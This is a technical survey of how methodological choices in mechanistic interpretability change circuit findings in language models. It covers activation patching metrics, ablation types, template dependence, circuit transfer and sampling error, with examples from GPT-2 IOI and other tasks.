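The probability metric misses the head that lowers the logit by 2 but detects a head that raises it by only 1. Logit difference would score the first and last heads as +2 and −2. The problem worsens with stronger corruption. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. The probability metric then missed both negative name movers, while logit difference could still detect them. Noise leaves a probability of about 0.13, which explains why head 11.10 reappears in the noise rows.

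A metric can also exaggerate effects by dividing by a small probability. One metric, from earlier work on arithmetic in GPT-J, divides the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. After token replacement that probability is usually tiny, which magnifies the differences between layers. When Zhang and Nanda applied this metric to the same patches, they got an extremely pronounced peak.

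On the factual prompts, the metric changed which of the subject's tokens seemed to matter most. With token replacement, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when measured by logit difference.

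Patching several layers together can also make a result more pronounced. Using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as Meng and colleagues had, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 to 1.75 times as high, depending on window size. They suggest that joint patching blocks corrupted information from flowing between the restored layers, or that the layers do something together that none can do alone. Under either explanation, the result applies to the whole window and should not be attributed to its middle layer.

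Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement and logit difference where the task allows them. These seem like sensible defaults, but they do not specify which token to replace, and if all researchers use them, they will all miss the same things.

### Published circuits under other ablations

The same problem affects tests of whole circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders identify six choices, besides the metric, that researchers make when they ablate part of a transformer.

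| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or learned features |
| What to ablate | A component's whole output, one edge, or one complete path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value from another prompt, or a value computed from noisy embeddings |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those where the circuit is said to operate |
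| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same methodological choices. It then varied the test used on the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. The original test mean-ablated heads outside the circuit at the token positions that the circuit specifies.

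Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially, and the median across prompts was well over 100% at the specified positions. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because the original account describes particular connections between heads, which an edge-level test checks most directly. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit leaves every connection among the circuit's own heads intact, including ones that are not in the original account. The 87% is therefore the score of a somewhat larger circuit than the one Wang and colleagues proposed.

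Other choices also changed the score. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when ablating heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Even within the original dataset, the circuit scored higher on prompts where the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John gave") than on those where it came second. Computing the mean activations from more prompts raised the score too.

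Some of the variation came from how the scores were averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before computing a percentage, but one could instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%, but averaging the two percentages gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. On the real prompts, the second method also gave substantially higher scores.

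The results for single prompts varied widely, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. These outliers probably reflect the metric more than the circuit, because the metric divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. If the full model's difference is 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 1 scores 10,000%. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few very small logit differences cannot explain. A circuit that is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others can get a good average without matching the model on most of them.

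Miller and colleagues found similar problems with the docstring circuit, the proposed explanation of how the four-layer model completes Python documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) had reported that the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the full model. They described the circuit in terms of edges and particular token positions, but tested it by resample-ablating the heads outside it at every position. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit did far better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Restricting the circuit to its stated positions greatly lowered its score, so it probably relies on computation at positions that the description leaves out, an error the original test could not have revealed.

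A third case is a circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B for naming a famous athlete's sport. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation. This is worse than the 33% expected from random guessing among the three sports, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so pushed the model towards a specific wrong answer. Miller and colleagues accept that the 0% does not refute Nanda and colleagues, who wanted only to locate where the model recalls the sport.

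### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that one can identify the best circuit for a set of prompts only after specifying how to ablate everything else. Their clearest example uses a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler called Tracr rather than from training. Tracr compiled them from a known program that gives, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

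One edge in this transformer runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The program uses only the character positions carried by this edge, and these are the same for every string. Resample ablation therefore doesn't change the answer, because the replacement activation contains the same positions. Zero ablation erases the positions and breaks the program. So the edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but can be left out under resample ablation, even though its function is known exactly.

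Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three algorithms that search for circuits automatically, and counted the circuit required under zero ablation as correct. All three algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, under which the required circuit is different, so they appeared to miss edges. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, then rescored all three against the circuit required under resample ablation. All three recovered it perfectly.

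For IOI, the equivalent question is whether the task includes deciding that the next word should be a name. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so an average over such prompts preserves this information and mean ablation leaves it in place. Zero ablation removes it. (An average over ordinary web text would remove most of it too, so "mean ablation" is not a complete description until one says what the mean is over.)

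Some of the disagreement between ablations is therefore legitimate, since they answer different questions, but not all of it is. For example, it is hard to think of a question about GPT-2 whose answer should depend on how many prompts were used to compute the mean.

### Replacing a component with its best constant

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to settle at least the choice of replacement value. They argue that an ablation harms a model by deleting information that the component carried, which is what researchers want to measure, but can also harm it by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, if resample ablation swaps in an S-inhibition head's output from a prompt where the repeated name comes first, the model loses the signal that the repeated name came second and receives the opposite signal. The 0% score on the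 sports task also seems to be a case of spoofing.

Optimal ablation replaces component A with the same constant on every prompt, and chooses the constant that harms the model least:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with A set to a, full model)

The average is over the task's prompts, and the loss L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's. Li and Janson use KL divergence for L in their circuit experiments. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the component's mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

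A constant carries no information about the particular prompt, so the deletion is complete. If the search finds the constant with the lowest average loss, that loss is no higher than under zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and mean ablation use constants that the search could have chosen. Resample ablation draws a value at random from other prompts, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from many possible constants, which cannot be lower than the minimum. Li and Janson attribute any excess loss under the older methods to spoofing.

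By this measure, the excess was large for zero, resample and mean ablation. For the median attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. It was 88.9% of the loss from a carefully matched corrupted prompt with random names. Optimal ablation and the matched prompts also ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero ablation and the matched prompts.

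The choice of ablation also changed how good the published IOI circuit looked. Under the older methods, Li and Janson's search algorithm found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% less loss than the published one, which makes the published circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They take this as a point in favour of their method, since people who had studied the model closely had chosen the published circuit. That argument is a little circular if the aim is to find out whether the published circuit is right. (Li and Janson also used an optimal constant in place of noise to trace where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and found more sharply localised effects.)

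Optimal ablation is a good way to measure how well the model could do without a component, but it is less clearly a measure of how much the model ordinarily relies on that component. The best constant can also supply information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the choice of prompts still helps to define the task. When researchers fit constants for everything outside a circuit, some of the circuit's good score may come from the fitting. They also still have to make other choices, including which metric to use and whether to ablate components or edges.

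### Thousands of analyses of one task

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 mostly varied a few choices at a time. In August 2026, a single researcher posted a preprint that varied seven in combination for IOI in GPT-2 small, including the metric and the random seed. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions, and the researcher wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same tool would file the same statement about a model.

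Each combination of choices is a specification. The researcher registered 15,840 of them before starting, taking every option from a published implementation. For each one, software searched for a circuit, and a fixed program described the circuit in a short structured statement. Only the 7,561 specifications that met a criterion set in advance counted.

The main result is the flip rate, the proportion of pairs of specifications that lead to different statements. If ten specifications lead to statement A five times, B three times and C twice, there are 45 pairs. Of these, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 69%. In the study it was 73.2%. Only 41.1% of the specifications led to the most common statement. The two most common statements differed on a basic point, with one referring to early layers and the other to late layers.

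A flip rate can be higher than the share of analyses that disagree with the majority. If 90% of analyses agree and the rest all give one other answer, the flip rate is 18%. The 73.2% rate here is far above that, and agreeing on a metric would help only modestly. The metric was the most influential of the seven choices, but the flip rate was still 59.4% among specifications that shared one.

Circuit size mattered more. The researcher had not treated it as one of the seven choices, because it follows from the rule that decides which edges to keep. But the statements mentioned size, and the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, so many pairs differed only in size. When the researcher compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That was still above the limit the researcher had set beforehand, but well over half of the headline flip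 rate reflects disagreement about how large a circuit to report.

However, the 27.1% makes small circuits look more stable than they were. Here are the figures for some of the sizes, with random circuits for comparison:

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
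| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, every discovered circuit led to the same statement, which lowers the average rate of disagreement. Without those two sizes, circuits of equal size disagree in about 45% of pairs. That figure seems more relevant to anyone hoping to explain a behaviour with a small part of the network.

With size fixed, random circuits had an overall flip rate of 38.2%, compared with 27.1% for the discovered ones, so the search does produce more agreement than chance. The advantage is clearest for small circuits. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits agreed more, but only because they touch so much of the model. A random set of 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so the program describes every such set in the same way.

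The circuits also had little in common, with a median Jaccard overlap of 4%. Size distorts this number too. If a 10-edge circuit lies inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap is only 0.1%. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits for copying sequences in Pythia models, and argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with few shared edges may still do the same thing.

There are good reasons not to treat 73.2% as a general error rate for circuit research. The study covers one model and one task, and it discarded 52.3% of its specifications, which left some metrics better represented than others. Each option came from published work, but crossing them all produces combinations that a careful analyst might never choose, such as the mismatches that Miller and colleagues criticise. The figure is also not necessarily a lower bound, because adding analyses that mostly agree with each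 other would lower the flip rate. The preprint calls it a lower bound because the study left out at least one defensible choice, optimal ablation, which the software did not offer.

The researcher has also registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, with three random seeds instead of five and success criteria fixed in advance. The researcher had not run it when the preprint appeared.

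## The same task in different prompts

The previous comparisons changed the corruption, the metric or the ablation but kept the task's prompts. One can also keep the method and reword the prompts so that a person would still describe the task the same way. A patching result should still hold after the rewording if it shows how the model does the task, but it may not if it shows only how the model handles one sentence frame.

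### Prompts on which the IOI algorithm should fail

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed has no name left to output when both names occur twice. They tested the model, but not the circuit, on such sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested both in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave", so that the right name, "Mary", occurs twice, as does the wrong name, "John". In another version they also added "Mary sat on a bench". "Mary" then occurs three times, and a circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John".

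These are the average logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model gets worse but still gives "Mary" the higher probability, by odds of about 8 to 1 with two mentions and 3 to 1 with three. The published circuit hardly gets worse. With three mentions, its logit difference is 2.6 times the model's, even though these prompts should have made the circuit fail.

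The reason is that the test mean-ablates every connection outside the circuit. On ordinary prompts only "John" is repeated, so the published circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from any other name. When Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit on the new prompts, the ablation erased the signal that "Mary" was repeated too. This left the circuit able to detect only the repetition of "John", so it suppressed "John" every time, which favored the correct answer.

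The team calls this "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject, "John". They traced it through the heads. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much. The difference starts at duplicate token head 3.0 and passes through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually gets the answer right.

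To find out what the model does on these prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths from the repeated "Mary". On prompts that mention Mary twice, adding ten edges brought the circuit to 77% of the model's logit difference. On prompts that mention her three times, adding twenty brought it to 79%. Both new circuits kept all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. They overlap with it partly because the team built them by adding to it. But the team also repeated the path patching across all the model's heads, and the same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects.

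So the list of heads generalised well, but the algorithm meant to summarise what they do did not. Both names now produce a "repeated" signal at the S-inhibition heads, so something else must determine which one is suppressed. Nainani and colleagues explain only part of how this happens. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

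### The same head with different inputs

Name order matters on ordinary IOI prompts as well. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and compares the circuits for similarity. Its method, ACC++, uses no patching or corrupted prompts, so differences between the circuits cannot come from differences in the corruption.

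ACC++ asks why an attention head attends where it does. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for a pair of positions is

score = x_d · Ω x_s = sum over k of σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

where x_d is the residual stream at the position that attends, x_s is the residual stream at the position it attends to, and Ω is a matrix computed from the head's weights. The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of Ω. It splits the score into terms, each of which reads one direction (u_k) at the first position and one direction (v_k) at the second. The residual stream is itself a sum of what earlier components wrote, so the score splits further, into contributions from each component along each direction. Franco and colleagues call one such contribution a signal. They remove the most influential signals until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold, record those signals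 as edges, and then repeat the process for the heads that sent them.

They applied this to IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording within them. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which were small and followed the wording. A prompt set with both name orders but only one wording might therefore represent the task reasonably well for GPT-2 and poorly for Pythia, and a researcher could not predict this from the task alone.

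Franco and colleagues then compared a typical circuit from each GPT-2 cluster. Many signals were the same, but those received by name mover head 9.9 differed so much that their cosine similarity was negative. When the answer is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final position, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions match. When the answer is the first name, this feature cannot identify it, and head 9.9 relies on what seem to be more general cues about parallel structure.

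Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 identifies the answer by different mechanisms in the two cases, but the negative similarity alone doesn't show this. Wang and colleagues had already found that the S-inhibition heads mainly signal the position of the repeated name, and such a signal should take opposite values for the two orders even if the mechanism is the same. The features themselves also seem to differ, which is stronger evidence, but it depends on automatic descriptions that Franco and colleagues call suggestive. In GPT-2, 63% of the descriptions fitted the contexts where the signal was strong significantly better than they fitted random ones, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

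Either way, patching head 9.9 would probably show that it matters for both name orders, and a researcher could easily conclude that it works the same way in both.

The same pattern appears across languages. Franco and colleagues translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model mostly reused the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance on the languages' family tree. That correlation comes from only six pairs of languages, and much of it could come from the difference between English and the three Romance languages.

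### How much circuits overlap between templates

The split is sharper for subject-verb agreement. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used prompts such as "The book on the table", which needs a singular verb next, and "The books on the table", which needs a plural one. They scored edges with a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. This made it practical to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from many templates. They chose a circuit size at which the average faithfulness score was within 0.2 of perfect.

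In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group had substantial Jaccard overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit), but circuits in different groups had almost none. Resampling prompts from a single template can also change the circuit, but the substantial overlap within each group makes it unlikely that chance alone caused the split.

Some of these templates require the model to do quite different things, even though a linguist would class them all as agreement. In "The teacher from the parents", the corrupted prompt changes "teacher", and attention heads have to carry that noun's number past another noun to the last position. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb agrees with "parent", so the corrupted prompt changes the last word, whose number is already available at that position. This difference could account for at least some of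 the low overlap, although the templates also differ in other ways.

Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M, and for the IOI and greater-than tasks. But in the greater-than task, where the templates differ in the tens digit of the starting year, the circuits changed gradually from one template to the next. The IOI result for GPT-2 is also weaker than the one for agreement, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges, did not reach the chosen level of faithfulness.

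Wu and colleagues argue that since there is no limit to the number of templates, it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers a whole task. The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the number of templates. Their 30 agreement templates produced two main groups of circuits in GPT-2 small, not 30. If new templates kept falling into those two groups, a pair of circuits might cover the task well enough. The difficulty is that nobody can yet tell, without testing it, which group a new template will belong to or whether it will form a third. (And circuits with little overlap may still compute the same thing.)

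One possible remedy is to train models with most of their weights set to zero. Earlier work found that such sparse models have smaller task circuits. Wu and colleagues tested whether sparsity also forces a model to use one circuit for all templates. They used two Python tasks, closing a string with the matching quotation mark and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". All circuits contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

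| Model | Overlap between templates, quotation marks | Overlap between templates, else/elif |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights comes closest to the dense model in how well it predicts text, and its overlap between templates was no higher on either task. Among the sparse models, this overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks. A model with fewer weights may have to reuse them across tasks. Two random sets, each containing 5.2% of the edges, would have an overlap of under 0.03, so the circuits for different templates do have a good deal in common in all of these models.

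### Whether a circuit works on another wording

Overlap compares lists of edges. A more direct test is to find a circuit on one prompt and run it on another. Wu and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small in which this goes badly wrong. Prompt 93 is "The senators like to watch television shows and", and its corrupted version puts the subject and its verb in the singular. Prompt 858 is "The teachers the parent", and its corrupted version changes the last word to "parents". These are the scores on each prompt:

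| | Prompt 93 | Prompt 858 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, clean prompt | +0.353 | +0.120 |
| Circuit found on the same prompt | +0.336 | +0.072 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | +0.257 | −0.224 |

The numbers are probability differences, meaning the total probability of verbs that agree with the clean prompt's subject minus the total for verbs that don't. On prompt 858, the circuit found on that prompt gives singular verbs 7 percentage points more probability than plural ones. The circuit found on prompt 93 gives plural verbs 22 points more. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the transferred circuit driving the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. (Their table's caption calls the task IOI, and their text describes the intended direction as plural. The prompts are plainly about agreement, and "The teachers the parent" needs a singular verb.)

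The figures don't quite establish a push in the wrong direction. In this test, edges outside the circuit keep their values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which favours plural verbs. An empty circuit would therefore probably score below zero already, and the table omits that starting value. The interpretation depends on it, as these invented starting values show:

| Assumed score with an empty circuit | Effect restored by its own circuit | Effect restored by the other circuit |
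|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 78% | −56% |
| −0.224 | 86% | 0% |
| −0.30 | 89% | 18% |

The transferred circuit pushes towards the wrong verbs if the empty circuit scores −0.10, but weakly towards the right ones if the empty circuit scores −0.30. Either way, the model ends up preferring the wrong kind of verb, so trying to control agreement with this circuit would fail on prompt 858.

The reverse transfer worked much better. On prompt 93, the circuit from prompt 858 scored +0.257, which is at least 73% of the full effect if the empty circuit scores zero or less. The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164, far more than the 18 or so expected by chance. But one could not predict from this overlap that transfer would succeed in one direction and fail in the other.

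One-way transfer is common. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For IOI, for example, they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the one found on the second variant by more than sampling noise would explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

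| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must then complete "Box D contains the". This task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect its results. Across the other three tasks, 15 of 35 pairs transferred both ways. The results for repeated sequences show that changing the wording does not always matter.

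In Qwen, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Overlap between these circuits fell gradually with distance in the list, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for three. This may be because the harder variant needs everything the easier one needs and something more. Rai and colleagues point out that partial overlap between different mechanisms could also produce one-way transfer, so they treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms.

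### When averaging hides the difference

Most researchers would not notice such differences, because they average the edge scores over all their prompts before choosing a circuit. To test how much averaging can hide, Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, and looked for a single circuit in Llama using the top 5% of edges.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
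|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task alone, but it wasn't a common mechanism for both. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search could keep 5% of the model's edges, which left room for the important parts of both circuits.

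This seriously weakens any argument that high faithfulness shows a single mechanism. If a circuit can score well on two tasks as different as addition and remembering what is in a box, it can also score well on two wordings of one task that the model handles differently. Using more templates to make a finding general makes it more likely to combine different mechanisms, unless one also reports the results for each template.

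Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they list the edges that account for 99% of the total attribution score. They compress each list to 20 numbers, group the prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and find one circuit per group. On a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences in GPT-2, this produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The resulting circuits generally worked on their own task and not on the other. Circuits found from random groups of the same prompts worked on both tasks, as one would expect from averaging.

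The method worked less well within a single task. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, the groups matched the variants closely, and the circuits showed a clear division in four cases and a weaker one in a fifth. Random splits showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than splitting at random. The researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because the algorithm's own estimate produced too many. Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems appropriate.

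### Heads that matter in seven constructions

Some patching results do carry over to quite different sentences. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) studies filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "who" stands for something missing later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete because "who" is the object of "liked", whereas "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her". Linguists find the same dependency in other constructions, such as relative clauses, questions, and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared".

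Kumon and Yanaka patched attention heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream in Pythia 1B for seven of these constructions. They scored each patch by the average fall in the logit difference when they replaced an activation with its value from the contrasting sentence. The pattern of scores was much the same in all seven. A few heads, especially 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, had large effects at the final verb, and the effect of patching the residual stream there rose sharply at about the same depth. Control sentences about capital cities, with a similar distance between the important words, gave a different pattern, so the heads don't carry just any information across that distance.

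Kumon and Yanaka varied the fillers and the possible answers, and repeated the patching with new vocabulary and a new template for each construction. The scores stayed consistent, which makes it less likely that particular words explain the result. However, a method that trains a direction to swap, instead of swapping the whole activation, did poorly on the new sentences. They saw the same trend in a small set of naturally occurring sentences, and found shared patterns in larger Pythia models and in two Gemma 3 models, though in different layers.

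Kumon and Yanaka also patched eight constructions that permit words like "any" and "ever", such as negation ("No student has liked any") and conditionals. Linguists have tried to explain these with a single principle too, but the components with the largest effects differed between constructions. This makes the filler-gap result more convincing, because it suggests the method could have found differences there as well.

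The seven filler-gap constructions share their main heads, while the templates for subject-verb agreement had almost no edges in common, but the two studies used different models and measured different things. A few heads can have the largest effects in every construction while hundreds of less important edges vary. Nainani and colleagues likewise found the same heads with additional edges. The filler-gap sentences are also alike in that the filler always comes early and its effect always appears at the last verb. Information therefore has to travel forward in all seven, which wasn't true of all the agreement templates.

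Similar patching scores also don't show whether the heads carry the same information each time. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 matters for both name orders, but the signals that direct it differ. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the outputs of heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 by factors of up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences generally rose or stayed at its ceiling, including for kinds of gap that the patching experiments had not covered. This is good evidence that the heads matter well beyond the original prompts, but Kumon and Yanaka did not compare the signals behind the heads' behavior across prompts.

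But accuracy also rose for other kinds of grammar, including agreement between a verb and a distant subject, and on sentences with words like "any". Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track hierarchical sentence structure more generally. If so, calling them "filler-gap heads" would understate what they do.

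## Sampling error in patching results

Patching effects vary between prompts even when the template stays the same. Running one pair twice gives the same result, but replacing "Mary" with "Anna" can change it. Anyone who says that a head matters for a task is therefore estimating its effect across all possible pairs from the ones they tested.

### One pair and the average

For pair number i, one can write

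effect_i = μ + d_i

where μ is the average effect over the whole population of pairs and d_i is this pair's deviation from it. The population might be every sentence that a template and a list of names can produce. If the deviations have standard deviation σ, the average over n independently chosen pairs has a standard error of σ/√n. A hundred pairs therefore estimate μ ten times as precisely as one pair does.

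Even a perfect estimate of μ can be a poor description of what a head does. Suppose head A raises the logit difference by 0.1 on every pair, while head B raises it by 0.5 on 60% of pairs and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 0.1, so more prompts won't separate their averages. Head B might raise the logit of whichever name comes first, which increases the logit difference when that name is the right answer and decreases it otherwise. If the dataset had equal numbers of these two kinds of pair, head B's average would be zero and a sweep would miss it. The standard deviation (0 for head A, 0.49 for head B) or a histogram of the effects shows the difference between the heads.

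### The largest of 144 effects

Researchers usually patch every head and then look at the ones with the largest effects, which makes chance more of a problem than if they had chosen a head in advance.

Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has any average effect on a task, and that the deviations are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a single pair, the largest of the 144 effects would be about 0.26 on average. Someone who looked at that head alone would see an effect 2.6 standard deviations above zero and might think it unlikely to be chance. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the expected maximum to about 0.026. Searching over edges makes the problem worse. With about 32,000 edges, the largest effect on one pair would be near 0.41. (Real deviations are neither independent nor normal. Positive correlation between heads tends to lower the maximum, and occasional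 extreme values raise it.)

Averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce false positives if the threshold shrinks along with the noise. Zhang and Nanda's threshold, two standard deviations from the mean across heads, does shrink with it. If all 144 effects were normally distributed noise, about 4.6% of them, or six or seven heads, would pass whether the experimenter averaged over one pair or a million. But chance is a poor explanation of their actual results. With token replacement and logit difference, they detected seven heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. Seven heads picked at random would all be in that circuit about three times in a million.

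The simplest remedy is to test the top head on fresh prompts. With 100 pairs, one could use 50 to choose a head and the other 50 to measure its effect. In the example where no head matters, the chosen head would average about 0.037 on the first 50 pairs, but its expected effect on the other 50 is zero, with a standard error of 0.014. The second measurement involves only one head, so it needs no correction for picking the largest of many effects. Fresh prompts also help when the head does matter, because the top head in a sweep usually ranks first partly by chance, and its measured effect is probably too high.

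### Circuits from resampled prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small for each prompt in the IOI and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP, a form of attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

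If an edge's effects were normally distributed across prompts, with a standard deviation of half the mean, about 2% of prompts would show an effect of the opposite sign. With a standard deviation equal to the mean, 16% would. Averages over 100 prompts would still be quite precise, with standard errors of only 5% and 10% of the mean respectively. But when a search builds a circuit from the edges whose average effects are above a cut-off, even small errors can change whether an edge close to the cut-off is included.

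Méloux and colleagues tested this with circuits found by EAP-IG, a more accurate relative of EAP, for IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and changed the prompts in three ways. A bootstrap draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They also generated new datasets from the same source and paraphrased the prompts. These are the averages over models and tasks:

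| Change to the prompts | Jaccard overlap | Edges in common, if circuits are the same size | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72% | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 88% | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 89% | 0.150 |

The third column is calculated from the second. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

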